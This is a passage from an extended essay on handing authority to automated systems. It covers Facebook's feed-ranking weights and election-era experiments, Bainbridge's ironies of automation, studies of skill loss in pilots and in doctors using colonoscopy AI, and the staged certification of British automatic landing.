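Engineers could once explain a Facebook feed ranking with a pocket calculator, but by 2013 the company had moved to machine learning and this was no longer possible. MarTech's *EdgeRank Is Dead* quotes Lars Backstrom, who managed the ranking engineers, as estimating that the model had as many as 100,000 weights. Its factors still included affinity, weight and time decay. Engineers still chose what the model optimized for, but they no longer set most of the weights.

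### Publishers and the Trending box

Publishers gained many readers from the feed. In 2015 the analytics company Parse.ly reported that Facebook had passed Google as a source of visitors to the news sites it tracked. BuzzFeed built its business on lists and quizzes that people would share, then used that audience to support a newsroom. Other publishers hired staff to write headlines for Facebook. These decisions made commercial sense, but together they left publishers reliant on software that another company could change without asking them.

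People did choose news in one part of Facebook, a box beside the feed called Trending Topics, which launched in 2014 and listed popular stories. Software suggested the topics, and contract editors approved them and wrote the descriptions. In May 2016 a technology news site reported a former contractor's claim that colleagues had kept conservative stories out. Facebook denied any systematic bias, but in August it dismissed the editors and left engineers to check the software's choices. Within days the box was promoting a false story that Fox News had fired the presenter Megyn Kelly. Facebook removed the box in 2018.

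The dismissal of the editors drew far more attention than the ranking of the feed, although many more people read the feed. Editors could be accused of bias, and dismissing them looked like an answer to the accusation. It was harder to hold anyone responsible for the software's errors.

### What a comment was worth in 2018

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family over professional content. He cited research that passive viewing harmed people's well-being. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, reported from leaked documents that the company was also worried about falling numbers of comments, likes and reshares. Their newspaper, the *Wall Street Journal*, belongs to a publisher that sells news to Facebook, but their account relies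 mainly on Facebook's own memos.

The documents give the points that Facebook assigned to each interaction:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare, or accepting an invitation | 30 |

Staff had little more than a month to choose these weights, according to a CNN report carried by KVIA. They surveyed tens of thousands of users and searched the company's data, then relied partly on trial and error.

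If the comment weight is changed to 30 and everything else stays the same, the bus report scores 48 and the column attacking cyclists scores 78. The column now ranks first, though neither post has gained any readers. The order reverses when a comment is worth more than about 12 likes.

The real system worked on predictions. For each post it estimated how likely a reader was to interact in each way, so a simplified score is

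$$\text{score} = \sum_k p_k v_k$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted chance of interaction $k$ and $v_k$ is its points. A 1% chance of a significant comment counts as much as a 30% chance of a like. A post that enrages one reader in a hundred enough to write a reply can therefore match one that nearly a third of readers would enjoy.

Publishers noticed the effect that autumn. Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts were spreading furthest. His example was a BuzzFeed list mocking white people, which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. He had an interest in changing the algorithm, but Facebook's data scientists were reaching similar conclusions. Researchers at the company reported in April 2019 that one Polish party had increased its share of negative posts from half to 80%, and the party's staff explicitly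 attributed the change to the new ranking. Such statements are better evidence of the ranking's effect than totals of online abuse. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but it followed clashes over Catalan independence, which could explain the rise on their own.

Some publishers lost a large part of their audience in the first half of 2018. Compared with the previous six months, traffic fell by 13% at BuzzFeed, 46% at Breitbart and 53% at Topix, a site for local community forums. These figures are for total visits, so other causes may have contributed, but Topix's former chief executive said that Facebook had been its main source of traffic. Readers could still go directly to a publisher's site, but the feed had critical authority for a business like Topix, because a change to Facebook's software could remove half its readers before it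 had found others.

### Turning politics down and up again

Facebook could still change its ranking, but it had difficulty deciding whether to do so. The technicians at Knight Capital, by contrast, could not find the fault in their system for 45 minutes. In April 2020 a Facebook team proposed removing a boost for posts that the software expected to spread through long chains of reshares. The company had already done this for civic and health information, and early tests had shown that it reduced false content. Zuckerberg was open to testing a wider change, but according to a memo by the team's leader he would not launch it if it seriously reduced "meaningful social interactions", the metric that the boost was meant to increase. The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show* reports that the company cut the weight of an emoji reaction from five likes to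 one and a half that year.

After supporters of Donald Trump attacked the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook began to reduce political content in users' feeds. Later that year it gave less weight to how likely users were to comment on or share a political post. News as a whole also became less visible, according to *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025). The analytics company Chartbeat recorded a 48% fall in Facebook referrals to news sites during 2023. In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that political content would return to the feeds of people who wanted it.

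Publishers had no say in any of these changes. Facebook said that user surveys had prompted the 2021 reduction in news, but publishers could see no sign that their readers had asked for it or for the increase in 2025.

### Switching the ranking off

The largest test of how feed ranking affects people took place during the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues randomly assigned consenting Facebook and Instagram users to about three months of either the usual feed or one that showed the newest posts first. The Instagram group alone had 21,373 people, according to *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French paper on responses to fake news.

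*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that users given a chronological feed spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half. But the researchers found no significant difference in political polarisation, knowledge of the news or turnout.

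Other experiments in the same project also changed the feed without measurably changing opinions. One removed reshared posts, and another cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) describes an experiment that cut exposure by about 70% to sources that repeatedly published misinformation. Most users had seen little of that content to begin with.

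Critics objected in 2024 that Facebook had altered its ranking while Guess and colleagues were measuring it. After the election, the company introduced emergency measures to limit false claims of voter fraud. These reduced misinformation in the ordinary feed, which the study compared with a chronological feed, and so may have made the chronological feed look worse than it normally would. Guess and colleagues acknowledged that a different algorithm could have produced different results, but stood by their findings for the feed as it ran at the time.

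The criticism most weakens the comparison of untrustworthy content, because the emergency measures acted directly on that content. It matters less for political attitudes, which hardly changed in any of the experiments, though all the experiments ran in the same unusual months. A feed's effect can depend heavily on the period. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a chronological feed and found that it reduced retweets on average but increased them in about a third of months.

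Meta, Facebook's owner, was involved in the 2020 project, although the academics had the final say over what they published. Michael Wagner, the outside academic who monitored the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but thought Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

The experiment also had a limit that no agreement with Meta could have removed. Participants with chronological feeds still had friends with ranked feeds, and those friends shared what the algorithm had shown them. The experiment therefore could not show what Facebook would have been like if it had never ranked posts.

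### Switching it on

When Twitter introduced a ranked timeline in 2016, it kept a randomly chosen group of nearly 2 million daily active accounts on the chronological one. Ferenc Huszár and colleagues, several of them Twitter employees, compared these accounts with those on the ranked timeline to measure how much ranking increased the reach of politicians' tweets. In six of the seven countries they studied, ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. They could not explain the difference, and they did not test whether ranking changed anyone's opinions.

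*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run in 2023, after Elon Musk had bought Twitter and renamed it X. Working independently of the company, the researchers paid 4,965 active American users to keep their feed set to either ranked or chronological for seven weeks. They knew which feed each person had used before, so they could measure the effects of turning ranking on and turning it off separately.

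Among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, those assigned to the ranked one moved towards conservative positions. About 25% thought the criminal investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The shift on an index of all the policy and news questions was small, at 0.12 standard deviations. Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party did not change. Among the 3,759 people who started on the ranked feed, turning it off had no significant effect on political opinions, as in the Facebook study.

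The researchers suggest that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts then also appeared in their chronological feeds. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the ranked feed contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts. If they are right, an experiment that only turns ranking off starts too late to detect the effect of ranking. But people who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from those who kept the default in ways the researchers could not measure.

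A smaller experiment changed the ranking itself. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), published in *Science* in 2025, used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in X users' feeds during the 2024 election campaign. Moving them down reduced reported anger by about 5 points and sadness by about 4, and moving them up had roughly the opposite effect. The changes in emotion faded after the experiment. The reranking had no measurable effect on how often people visited or reshared posts, which suggests that a platform could show less hostility without losing much activity. But the study was too small to rule out a modest loss of use, which would matter to a company that sells advertising.

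### Do feeds follow choices or form them?

Meta says its ranking uses thousands of signals to predict what each user will find most interesting. Users supply many of these signals when they like a post or join a group. On this view, the software merely carries out readers' wishes more efficiently than an editor could. Those wishes clearly matter. People choose whether to follow activists, and several experiments suggest that adults' political opinions are hard to change in a few months.

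But interactions are a poor guide to what people want to see. The Hill reports that Zuckerberg encouraged people to use the angry face on posts they disliked, while the formula counted each one as five likes. Facebook's repeated surveys in the summer of 2018 found that many users thought their feeds had got worse, although the new ranking was slowing the decline in comments. The software also learns only from reactions to posts it has selected, so it helped to create some of the preferences it detects. The new accounts that people followed in the X experiment are direct evidence of this.

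Users' choices about which accounts to follow can also conflict with their choices about what to click. Following an account is a deliberate request to see its posts, while clicking is a reaction to whatever appears. In the X experiment, news organisations supplied about 27% of posts in the chronological feed, which shows only accounts the user follows, and 11% in the ranked feed. Gauthier and colleagues found no change in how many news outlets people followed, even though users of the ranked feed saw less than half as much news.

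## What happened to the people meant to take over

Facebook's ranking software replaced nobody, but in most of the other cases people had once done the work and then stayed on as the fallback. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge doubted in 1983 that such people could do what designers expected of them. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about industrial plants and took some examples from cockpits. The argument runs in five steps:

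1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest. The leftovers include the hardest job, which is coping with situations that nobody foresaw.
2. Skills fade without use. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new output in a few smooth steps, while a novice overshoots and corrects. An expert who has only watched a screen for years may have become a novice again. Something has usually gone wrong by the time the operator takes over, so the job then needs more skill than usual.
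3. Understanding the current state takes time. Operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must act at once has very little to go on.
4. People cannot watch effectively for rare events for much more than half an hour. An alarm therefore has to do the watching, and somebody must notice if the alarm fails.
5. A company installs the computer because it decides better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its decisions. The operator can't follow the calculation in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

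Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of the time were "riding on their skills", meaning the skills of operators who had previously run the process by hand, and that later operators would not have that experience. If so, an automated system's early record is misleading, because the operators who can take over are most skilled at the start.

### Watching for rare faults

The half-hour figure comes from Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist who studied radar operators' attention in the 1940s. His volunteers watched a pointer step round a blank dial for two hours and reported the occasional double step. They missed roughly one in six during the first half-hour and about one in four after that. Bainbridge called sustained watching "impossible", which is too strong, since the volunteers still caught about three double steps in four. But an airline or a power company needs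 to catch dangerous faults far more reliably than that, so there is still a good case for alarms. Someone also has to notice when the alarms fail. At FirstEnergy in 2003, the operators took almost an hour and a half to learn that theirs had stopped.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had forty people use a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel themselves while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the participants with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at catching the malfunctions it missed.

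When monitoring was the participants' only task, they did it well, however reliable the routine was. That doesn't fit the idea that people miss faults because watching is dull. When they had other tasks, they seem to have given their attention to the ones that still needed them, which is reasonable until the routine fails. Giving a bored operator other work could therefore make the monitoring worse.

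Telling people to be more careful probably won't solve this. In their 2010 review of the research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both experts and beginners become complacent, that simple practice doesn't cure it, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. These findings are discouraging for the Army, which taught Patriot crews to question the computer's classifications after the shootdowns of 2003.

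### What pilots kept and what they lost

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator at NASA. The pilots had flown 17,844 hours on average, mostly in highly automated aircraft. Only two of them said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. (The flight director is a display that tells the pilot which control movements to make.)

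The pilots had mostly kept their handling skills. With both aids off during the arrival, they left their assigned course once in 48 chances. They missed 15% of speed targets and 10% of altitude targets, compared with 8% and 2% on autopilot. They struggled more in the hectic climb after an abandoned landing, where they missed 12 of 32 speed targets in one of the two manual settings.

The pilots did much worse at navigation. When they had to navigate without the flight management computer, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and climb-out without a significant error. Three descended below the lowest altitude on their chart. Nearly all of them remembered how to operate the older radio equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next. Casner told Inside Science that keeping track of this was "flat-out intellectual work".

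The researchers also switched off the cockpit's failure warnings without telling the pilots and made some instruments give false readings. In one test every airspeed reading was wrong, much as on Air France flight 447. All 16 pilots noticed something was odd, but 15 followed the false readings until the stall warning went off, and eight set it off four or more times. In the takeover inequality, $t_{\text{notice}}$ was short but $t_{\text{understand}}$ was long.

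The study had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, so it shows which skills were weak but not how much automation had weakened them. The copilot was working with the researchers and, unlike a real one, did not point out mistakes. Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots keep their navigation skills if they follow what the computer is doing. They asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about, and those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. With only 16 pilots, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.8. The inattentive pilots may also have been worse navigators for other reasons.

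So Bainbridge's second step holds better for thinking skills than for handling skills. An experiment in 1971 had found the same difference in pilots who stopped flying for four months. Casner and colleagues warn, though, that handling skills last only if pilots first learned them thoroughly, and that cutting back on basic training could invalidate their result. Bainbridge had the same worry about later operators.

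Evidence from real flights is harder to interpret. *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), written for the FAA by regulators, researchers and industry, covers 26 accidents. Investigators had identified manual handling errors in over 60% of them, and in over half they had found pilots too far removed from controlling the aircraft to be ready to take over. But a handling error in an emergency may only mean that the emergency was difficult. Almost every group interviewed for the report mentioned a possible decline in manual skills, but few could offer direct evidence because airlines did not usually collect it.

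### Doctors who work with AI

A study at four Polish centres examined whether doctors lose skill at colonoscopy after they start working with AI. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and some clinics use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The centres introduced such a tool in late 2021, and Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. Zhou (2025) reviews the study in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Romańczyk told Rogelberg (2025) of *Fortune* that the result had surprised him and that overreliance on AI might partly explain it.

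The patients in the two periods differed, and Zhou notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of doctors losing skill after using AI. In a three-year study in Japan, however, doctors kept their improved detection rates even in examinations without AI, according to *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about that study. The letter raises the concern that AI may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths, since the examinations without AI found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate of those with it.

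Even if the Polish drop is real, AI could still be worth having. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which it raised detection from 36.7% to 44.7%. Suppose a clinic gained those 8 points whenever the tool was on and lost the Polish 6 points whenever it was off. It would find more adenomas overall unless it did more than

$$\frac{8}{8+6} \approx 57\%$$

of its examinations without AI. The two figures come from different patients, so this is only a rough guide, and it counts a tiny growth the same as a dangerous one.

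The Polish doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, so they could lose a skill they already had. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes this loss from "never-skilling", in which trainees fail to develop a skill because AI does the work that would have taught it. The Polish study could not detect never-skilling, and a clinic might not notice it for years while its senior doctors were still there to catch mistakes.

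### Are people the weak part?

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, object to the emphasis on human failings in their own field, the study of how people work with machines. Bainbridge's argument can sound like a list of such failings. They trace the emphasis to Paul Fitts, an American psychologist who in 1951 compared people with machines function by function and stressed how fallible people were. The field has since tried to make workers more predictable, through training, procedures, design and automation. Hollnagel and Dekker think this wrongly treats human variability as a liability. In their view, variability keeps systems running because no designer fully anticipates the conditions of real work. In one example, anaesthetists with a new monitoring system had to work out an elaborate set-up before each heart operation so that they could follow rapid changes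 in blood pressure.

The FAA working group found that equipment malfunctions were a threat in 20% of normal flights, and that crews dealt with them. Malfunctions were involved in over half of the major incidents the group reviewed but only 15% of the accidents. Accident reports rarely record what pilots did right, so studying accidents alone makes them look less useful than they are.

But variability also includes the mistake of the petty officer on the Vincennes who reported a climbing airliner as descending, and the rating analysts' adjustments that made their ratings less accurate. People who successfully overruled a machine, such as the officers who dismissed the attack warnings of 1979 and 1980, usually had a second source of information and enough time to use it. Hollnagel and Dekker have no measure of how often improvisation helps or hurts, and the balance must vary from job to job.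 They largely agree about procedures with Bainbridge, who thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence.

### Practice, simulators, displays and stops

Practising by hand is the most direct way to slow skill loss. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, similarly proposes periodic "AI-off" practice for doctors. Judging by Casner's results, pilots need to practise navigating and diagnosing faults more than moving the controls. Performance is usually slightly worse during manual practice, and such practice is useless where no person could ever do the job, as with the relays that clear short circuits.

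Simulators cover faults that are too rare or too dangerous to practise for real. Suppose a fault occurs at random once in 100,000 flying hours. A pilot with the 17,844 hours that Casner's pilots averaged has a chance of

$$e^{-17{,}844/100{,}000} \approx 84\%$$

of never having met it. The more reliable the automation, the more its operators depend on simulators, which is why Bainbridge thought that the most successful systems might need the most spending on training. But instructors can only simulate faults they have thought of. Casner's pilots who said they sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others, possibly because airlines rehearse a few familiar failures. Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies instead.

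Better displays help people notice and understand a fault. Automation can hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. But displays can't help someone who isn't looking, and a display that depends on the failed computer may fail too. Adaptive automation is another approach, in which the computer and the operator pass tasks back and forth during the work. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues suggest in *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance* that it may keep the benefits of automation while reducing its drawbacks. The 1993 experiment gives it indirect support, since people caught more failures when the routine's reliability kept changing. Bainbridge opposed making computers fail on purpose because operators would stop trusting them, a problem that openly handing over a task avoids.

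All these remedies assume that a person has time to act. Bainbridge thought operators could shut a process down themselves if it could safely keep running for several minutes while they worked out what was wrong. She thought failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that a process should not be built if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

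An automatic stop works if the system has a safe state to stop in, as a stock market does. During a trading halt the companies go on operating, shareholders still own their shares and orders can wait, so the main drawback is that nobody can sell for a few minutes. An aircraft in flight has no such state, because it stays up only while it keeps moving and someone or something controls it. Switching off its automation hands the flying to the pilots at once, whether or not they are ready. Engineers can still stop a single function that the aircraft doesn't need, as Boeing did when it redesigned MCAS to stay inactive if the two sensors disagree. Power grids fall in between, since a relay can safely disconnect one line only if the others can carry its load. Robodebt would have been easy to stop, because the department could have held back its letters at any time without causing an emergency.

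### Which fallbacks were real

The table applies the takeover inequality to the main cases. Some entries for the time needed are how long people took, and others are estimates of how long a proper check would have taken.

| Case | Time available | Time a person needed | Was the fallback real? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 2010 | About 4 minutes for the steepest fall in futures | Probably several minutes, to judge whether prices were real | Partly. Some firms traded some of their stocks by hand |
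| Knight Capital, 2012 | Almost none, at about $10 million lost per minute | Staff took 45 minutes | Partly. Staff could have disconnected the system but had no clear guidance on when to |
| Qantas 72, 2008 | About 2 seconds in the first dive | The captain reacted at once | Not until the computers responded to his stick |
| Air France 447, 2009 | 46 seconds to the continuous stall warning, 263 to impact | More than 263 seconds for this crew | Yes for other crews, no for this one |
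| MCAS, 2018–19 | Less than 10 seconds in Boeing's simulator test | More than 10 seconds for one test pilot | Unreliable. One crew coped and two did not |
| Ohio, 2003 | Nearly 2 hours from the alarm failure to the cascade | Almost 1.5 hours just to learn that the alarms had failed | Nominal, for lack of information |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | 33 seconds | Longer, as operators switched reactors by hand | No |
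| US nuclear warning | About 6 minutes for the president | Up to 8 minutes for warning crews, by Blair's account | Yes for the officers checking sensors, close to nominal for the president |
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | About 1 minute | Unknown, but longer tracking would probably have corrected the error | Nominal |
| Triple-A mortgage securities | Years | No amount of time was enough without the models' assumptions | Nominal |
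| Robodebt, 2016–19 | Over 3 years | An enquiry to the employer in each case | Nominal, once recipients had replaced officers as the check |
| Facebook ranking, 2018 | About 6 months for Topix to lose half its visits | Longer, to find other readers | No, because publishers could not change the ranking |

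## Who noticed the transfers, and when

Takeover time matters once a fault has begun. People could have noticed how much the system had come to do alone long before that, and in most of these cases at least one person noticed it then.

The table compares the first documented warning about each transfer with the event that made the problem impossible to ignore, to test the common claim that such transfers come to light only after a failure. Choosing which extension was decisive takes judgement, and a different choice could move some dates by years. For news feeds, the earliest entry is activist Eli Pariser's book *The Filter Bubble* (2011), which argued that personalising software was determining what people saw without their knowledge.

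| Case | Decisive extension | First warning | Who gave it | Event that forced recognition | Years from warning to event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock trading | Rules favour automated quotes, 2005–06 | 2009 | Senator Ted Kaufman | Flash crash, 2010 | Under 1 |
| Airbus flight protection | A320 enters service, 1988 | By 1988 | Airlines, unions and regulators | None needed | – |
| MCAS | Low-speed redesign, 2016 | 2012 | A Boeing engineer | Lion Air crash, 2018 | 6 |
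| Ontario's relays | New setting, 1963 | None known | – | Blackout, 1965 | – |
| US launch on warning | Enters the war plan, 1979 | 1960 | National Security Council planners | False alarms, 1979–80 | 19 |
| Perimeter | Enters service, 1985 | None in public | – | Bruce Blair's disclosure, 1993 | – |
| Patriot | Automatic mode against Scuds, 1991 | 1992 | John Hawley, Army psychologist | Shootdowns, 2003 | 11 |
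| Mortgage ratings | Capital rules favour triple-A securities, 2002 | 2005 | A committee of central banks | Mass downgrades from 2007 | 2 |
| Robodebt | Averaging without officers' checks, 2015 | 2014 | Government lawyers | Federal Court cases, 2019 | 5 |
| Dutch childcare benefit | Harsher enforcement after 2013 | 2017 | Sandra Palmen and the Ombudsman | Parliamentary report, 2020 | 3 |
| Facebook's feed | Software orders the posts, 2009 | 2011 | Eli Pariser | Publishers lose traffic, 2018 | 7 |

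In eight of the eleven cases, a warning came before the event. For MCAS, launch on warning and Robodebt, it came before the system was given more authority. Some people therefore noticed in time, but the claim that nobody did is much closer to the truth for those who could have stopped the transfer.

Only the Ontario relays seem to have gone unnoticed, since their setting stayed the same while the power flow gradually rose to meet it. Hawley, Palmen and Boeing's engineer each saw a problem from inside their organisation but had no power to make anyone act. People with influence argued about the A320's limits and launch on warning, then accepted them. Harold Brown and Paul Nitze knew what was involved when they disagreed about launch on warning, so any mistake they made was not due to inattention.

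### Five explanations, each against one case

The British sociologist Barry Turner thought that disasters develop over years in which people miss or misread the signs. *Disaster Incubation* traces his name for this process to *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (Turner, 1976) compared public inquiries into three disasters and found common features, including rigid institutional beliefs, distracting decoy problems and neglect of complaints from outside. Complaints were neglected in Robodebt too, but misunderstanding doesn't explain the rest, because some officials understood the legal warning well enough to mislead the Ombudsman about it. *A incubação dos desastres*, a set of teaching slides on a later edition of Turner's book, points out that knowledge of risk is unevenly spread and asks who is surprised when a disaster happens.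 In Robodebt, tribunal members had been cancelling the debts for years, so they can't have been very surprised.

The American sociologist Charles Perrow looked instead at the structure of the technology. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that accidents are bound to happen in systems whose parts interact in unforeseeable ways and where one failure quickly sets off the next. The flash crash fits this description, since the fund's algorithm and the fast traders' software each did roughly what its owner intended, and the feedback loop between them caused the damage. Perrow's account also explains why the five-second halt worked, because it slowed the chain of events. It doesn't explain why automated trading grew unchecked, since the SEC had described that growth in print less than four months before the crash.

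In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan described how NASA came to launch the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. Engineers found unexpected damage to the booster rockets' seals on earlier flights, saw the shuttle return safely each time, and gradually widened their idea of acceptable damage. She called this the normalisation of deviance. Patriot's automatic mode took a similar course. The Army at first told crews not to use it, then relied on it in 1991 and judged the result a success. The Army had a good reason to change its rule, because ballistic missiles leave no time for anything slower. The deviance was extending the same trust to tracks that might be friendly aircraft.

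In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Rasmussen described a drift in which pressure to save money and effort keeps pushing work towards the boundary of safe operation. Ontario's relay setting was an almost literal boundary, and by the afternoon of the blackout one line was within about 5% of it, pushed there more by growing demand and broken generators than by cost-cutting. The operators did not know where the boundary was, so they could not have eased off as they approached it. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reports a simulation that reproduces the drift. This shows that the idea is coherent, but because the model was built around those pressures, it isn't evidence of how often real organisations give in to them.

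Langdon Winner, a political theorist, wrote in *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986) that people sleepwalk into new technologies and only later discover how their lives have been rearranged. This describes the publishers who hired staff to write for Facebook's feed, because none of them decided that another company's software should choose their readers. It describes Facebook poorly, because the company picked the feed's ranking weights, tested them and changed them when it wanted to.

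### How ordinary procedure hid the changes

All five explanations leave out some duller mechanisms that recur in the cases. One is the threshold for review. Suppose an organisation reviews any change that raises a limit by more than 10%. Seven successive increases of 9% would then raise the limit by

$$1.09^7 - 1 \approx 83\%$$

without a single review. Comparing each proposal with the last value that somebody reviewed, instead of with the current one, would catch the second increase. Even this rule would have missed the Ontario relays, because nobody changed them, and a rule that counts changes to equipment cannot detect a change in what surrounds it.

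A familiar name can also keep people from noticing a change, as it did with both MCAS and Robodebt. People have less reason to check when results are good. Triple-A mortgage securities paid reliably while house prices rose, so an investor who spent money on checking them would have earned less than one who did not. Changes can go unnoticed when responsibility is divided, as in the stock market, where no one had the job of looking at the whole. Secrecy prevented public scrutiny of Perimeter and, to a lesser degree, limited scrutiny of Robodebt, because the Australian tribunal did not publish its decisions against the scheme.

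### Hindsight and the missing successes

Two biases make all of this look clearer than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found in 1975 that people who knew how a historical conflict had ended judged that ending more predictable than people who did not. An investigator reading old e-mails also knows the outcome. Investigators will also find a broken rule in almost any accident, because workers never follow rules to the letter, according to Psych Safety's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, a summary of Rasmussen's paper. The summary adds that "human error" largely depends on which written procedure the investigator takes as the norm.

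An investigation after a failure will usually turn up a warning. Suppose 80% of failed projects have a worried memo in the files, and so do 50% of successful ones. Finding such a memo then raises the odds of failure by a factor of only 1.6. Nobody knows the second percentage, because nobody subpoenas the files of successful projects. Boeing's ten-second result is stronger evidence than most memos because it was a measurement that contradicted an assumption the company was relying on.

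The record is also skewed towards transfers that failed. Few people remember that replacing lift attendants with push buttons was ever a question of authority. If people noticed 900 of 1,000 transfers at the time, and 1% of those failed compared with 10% of the other 100, there would be 9 noticed failures and 10 unnoticed ones. More than half the inquiries would then report that the transfer took everyone by surprise, although people had noticed 90% of all transfers. The table has the same bias, because most of its cases are famous for going wrong.

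### Automatic landing

British work on automatic landing is a useful comparison because people planned the transfer in the open and it is well documented. The Blind Landing Experimental Unit, a government research team, demonstrated a complete system in a small aircraft in July 1950. Roy Easson, who worked there in the 1950s, recalls in *The development of Automatic Landing* that the unit had made more than 2,000 fully automatic landings by October 1958. The Royal Air Force needed its nuclear bombers to fly in any weather and accepted the system for the Vulcan in 1961. In December 1962 the minister of aviation told Parliament of over 10,000 safe landings, according to Hansard (1962), the official record, but he was still discussing with manufacturers how to fit a civil version.

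The Air Registration Board, which certified British airliners, wanted the risk of a fatal accident during an automatic landing to be below one in ten million. *The necessity for all weather operations*, an article from the period, calls this "a higher level than yet attained". Airlines had to satisfy the board before using automatic landing equipment in the weather it was designed for.

Test landings alone could never have shown that a system met that standard. If $n$ landings pass without an accident, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that the risk is below about $3/n$. Ten thousand safe landings put the limit at 3 in 10,000, 3,000 times the target. Reaching the target this way would have taken 30 million landings without an accident. Engineers therefore had to work out how each part could fail and how often.

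Take a landing in which the autopilot is indispensable for a time $t$ of 30 seconds, and let $M$ be the average time between its failures. With one autopilot, the target requires

$$\frac{t}{M} \le 10^{-7}, \quad\text{so}\quad M \ge 83{,}000 \text{ hours}$$

With two independent autopilots, either of which can finish the landing, both must fail:

$$\left(\frac{t}{M}\right)^2 \le 10^{-7}, \quad\text{so}\quad M \ge 26 \text{ hours}$$

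The 30-second figure is invented, and real systems are not fully independent, so designers needed much more than 26 hours. The calculation still shows why they duplicated everything. Lumsden, in *Autoland Development for the VC10*, reports that using a monitored pair lowered the reliability required of each autopilot to a practical level. The makers gave the two channels separate power supplies and circuits, because the calculation would not hold if one fault could affect both. The Hawker Siddeley Trident, a rival airliner, used three channels, so that two could outvote and eliminate a faulty third.

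The board then granted authority in steps. On 3 June 1965 it approved "autoflare", in which the Trident raised its own nose just before touchdown, and a week later 80 passengers landed that way at Heathrow (*Ear‐to‐ground*, 1965). That November the new minister, Roy Jenkins, said that fully automatic landing still needed more research before certification (Hansard, 1965). In 1968 the Trident received clearance to land itself in moderately poor visibility, but the captain still had to see the runway from a height of at least 100 feet to monitor the rest of the landing (*The Advance Towards Category Three Automatic Landings*, 1971).

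The Trident was cleared to land in fog in two stages, in 1972 and 1975. An aviation forum thread, *Trident autoland*, gives 4 November 1966 as the date when a Trident first landed at Heathrow in the worst grade of conditions it was later cleared for. If that date is right, the aircraft could land in those conditions nine years before it was cleared to do so.

The other British airliner, the Vickers VC10, never got that far. Flight tests on the third aircraft showed that the system let it float too long and touch down well along the runway, so the makers reprogrammed the computer. The monitoring also disconnected the autopilot whenever the channels disagreed, which happened too often, and the makers could not fix this. When the first channel dropped out, the second was often slightly out of step, and the jolt of the change-over disconnected it too. Lumsden writes that the disconnect rate never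 became acceptable for fog landings. In 1973 British Airways removed automatic landing from its VC10s, partly because they flew mostly to places with little fog.

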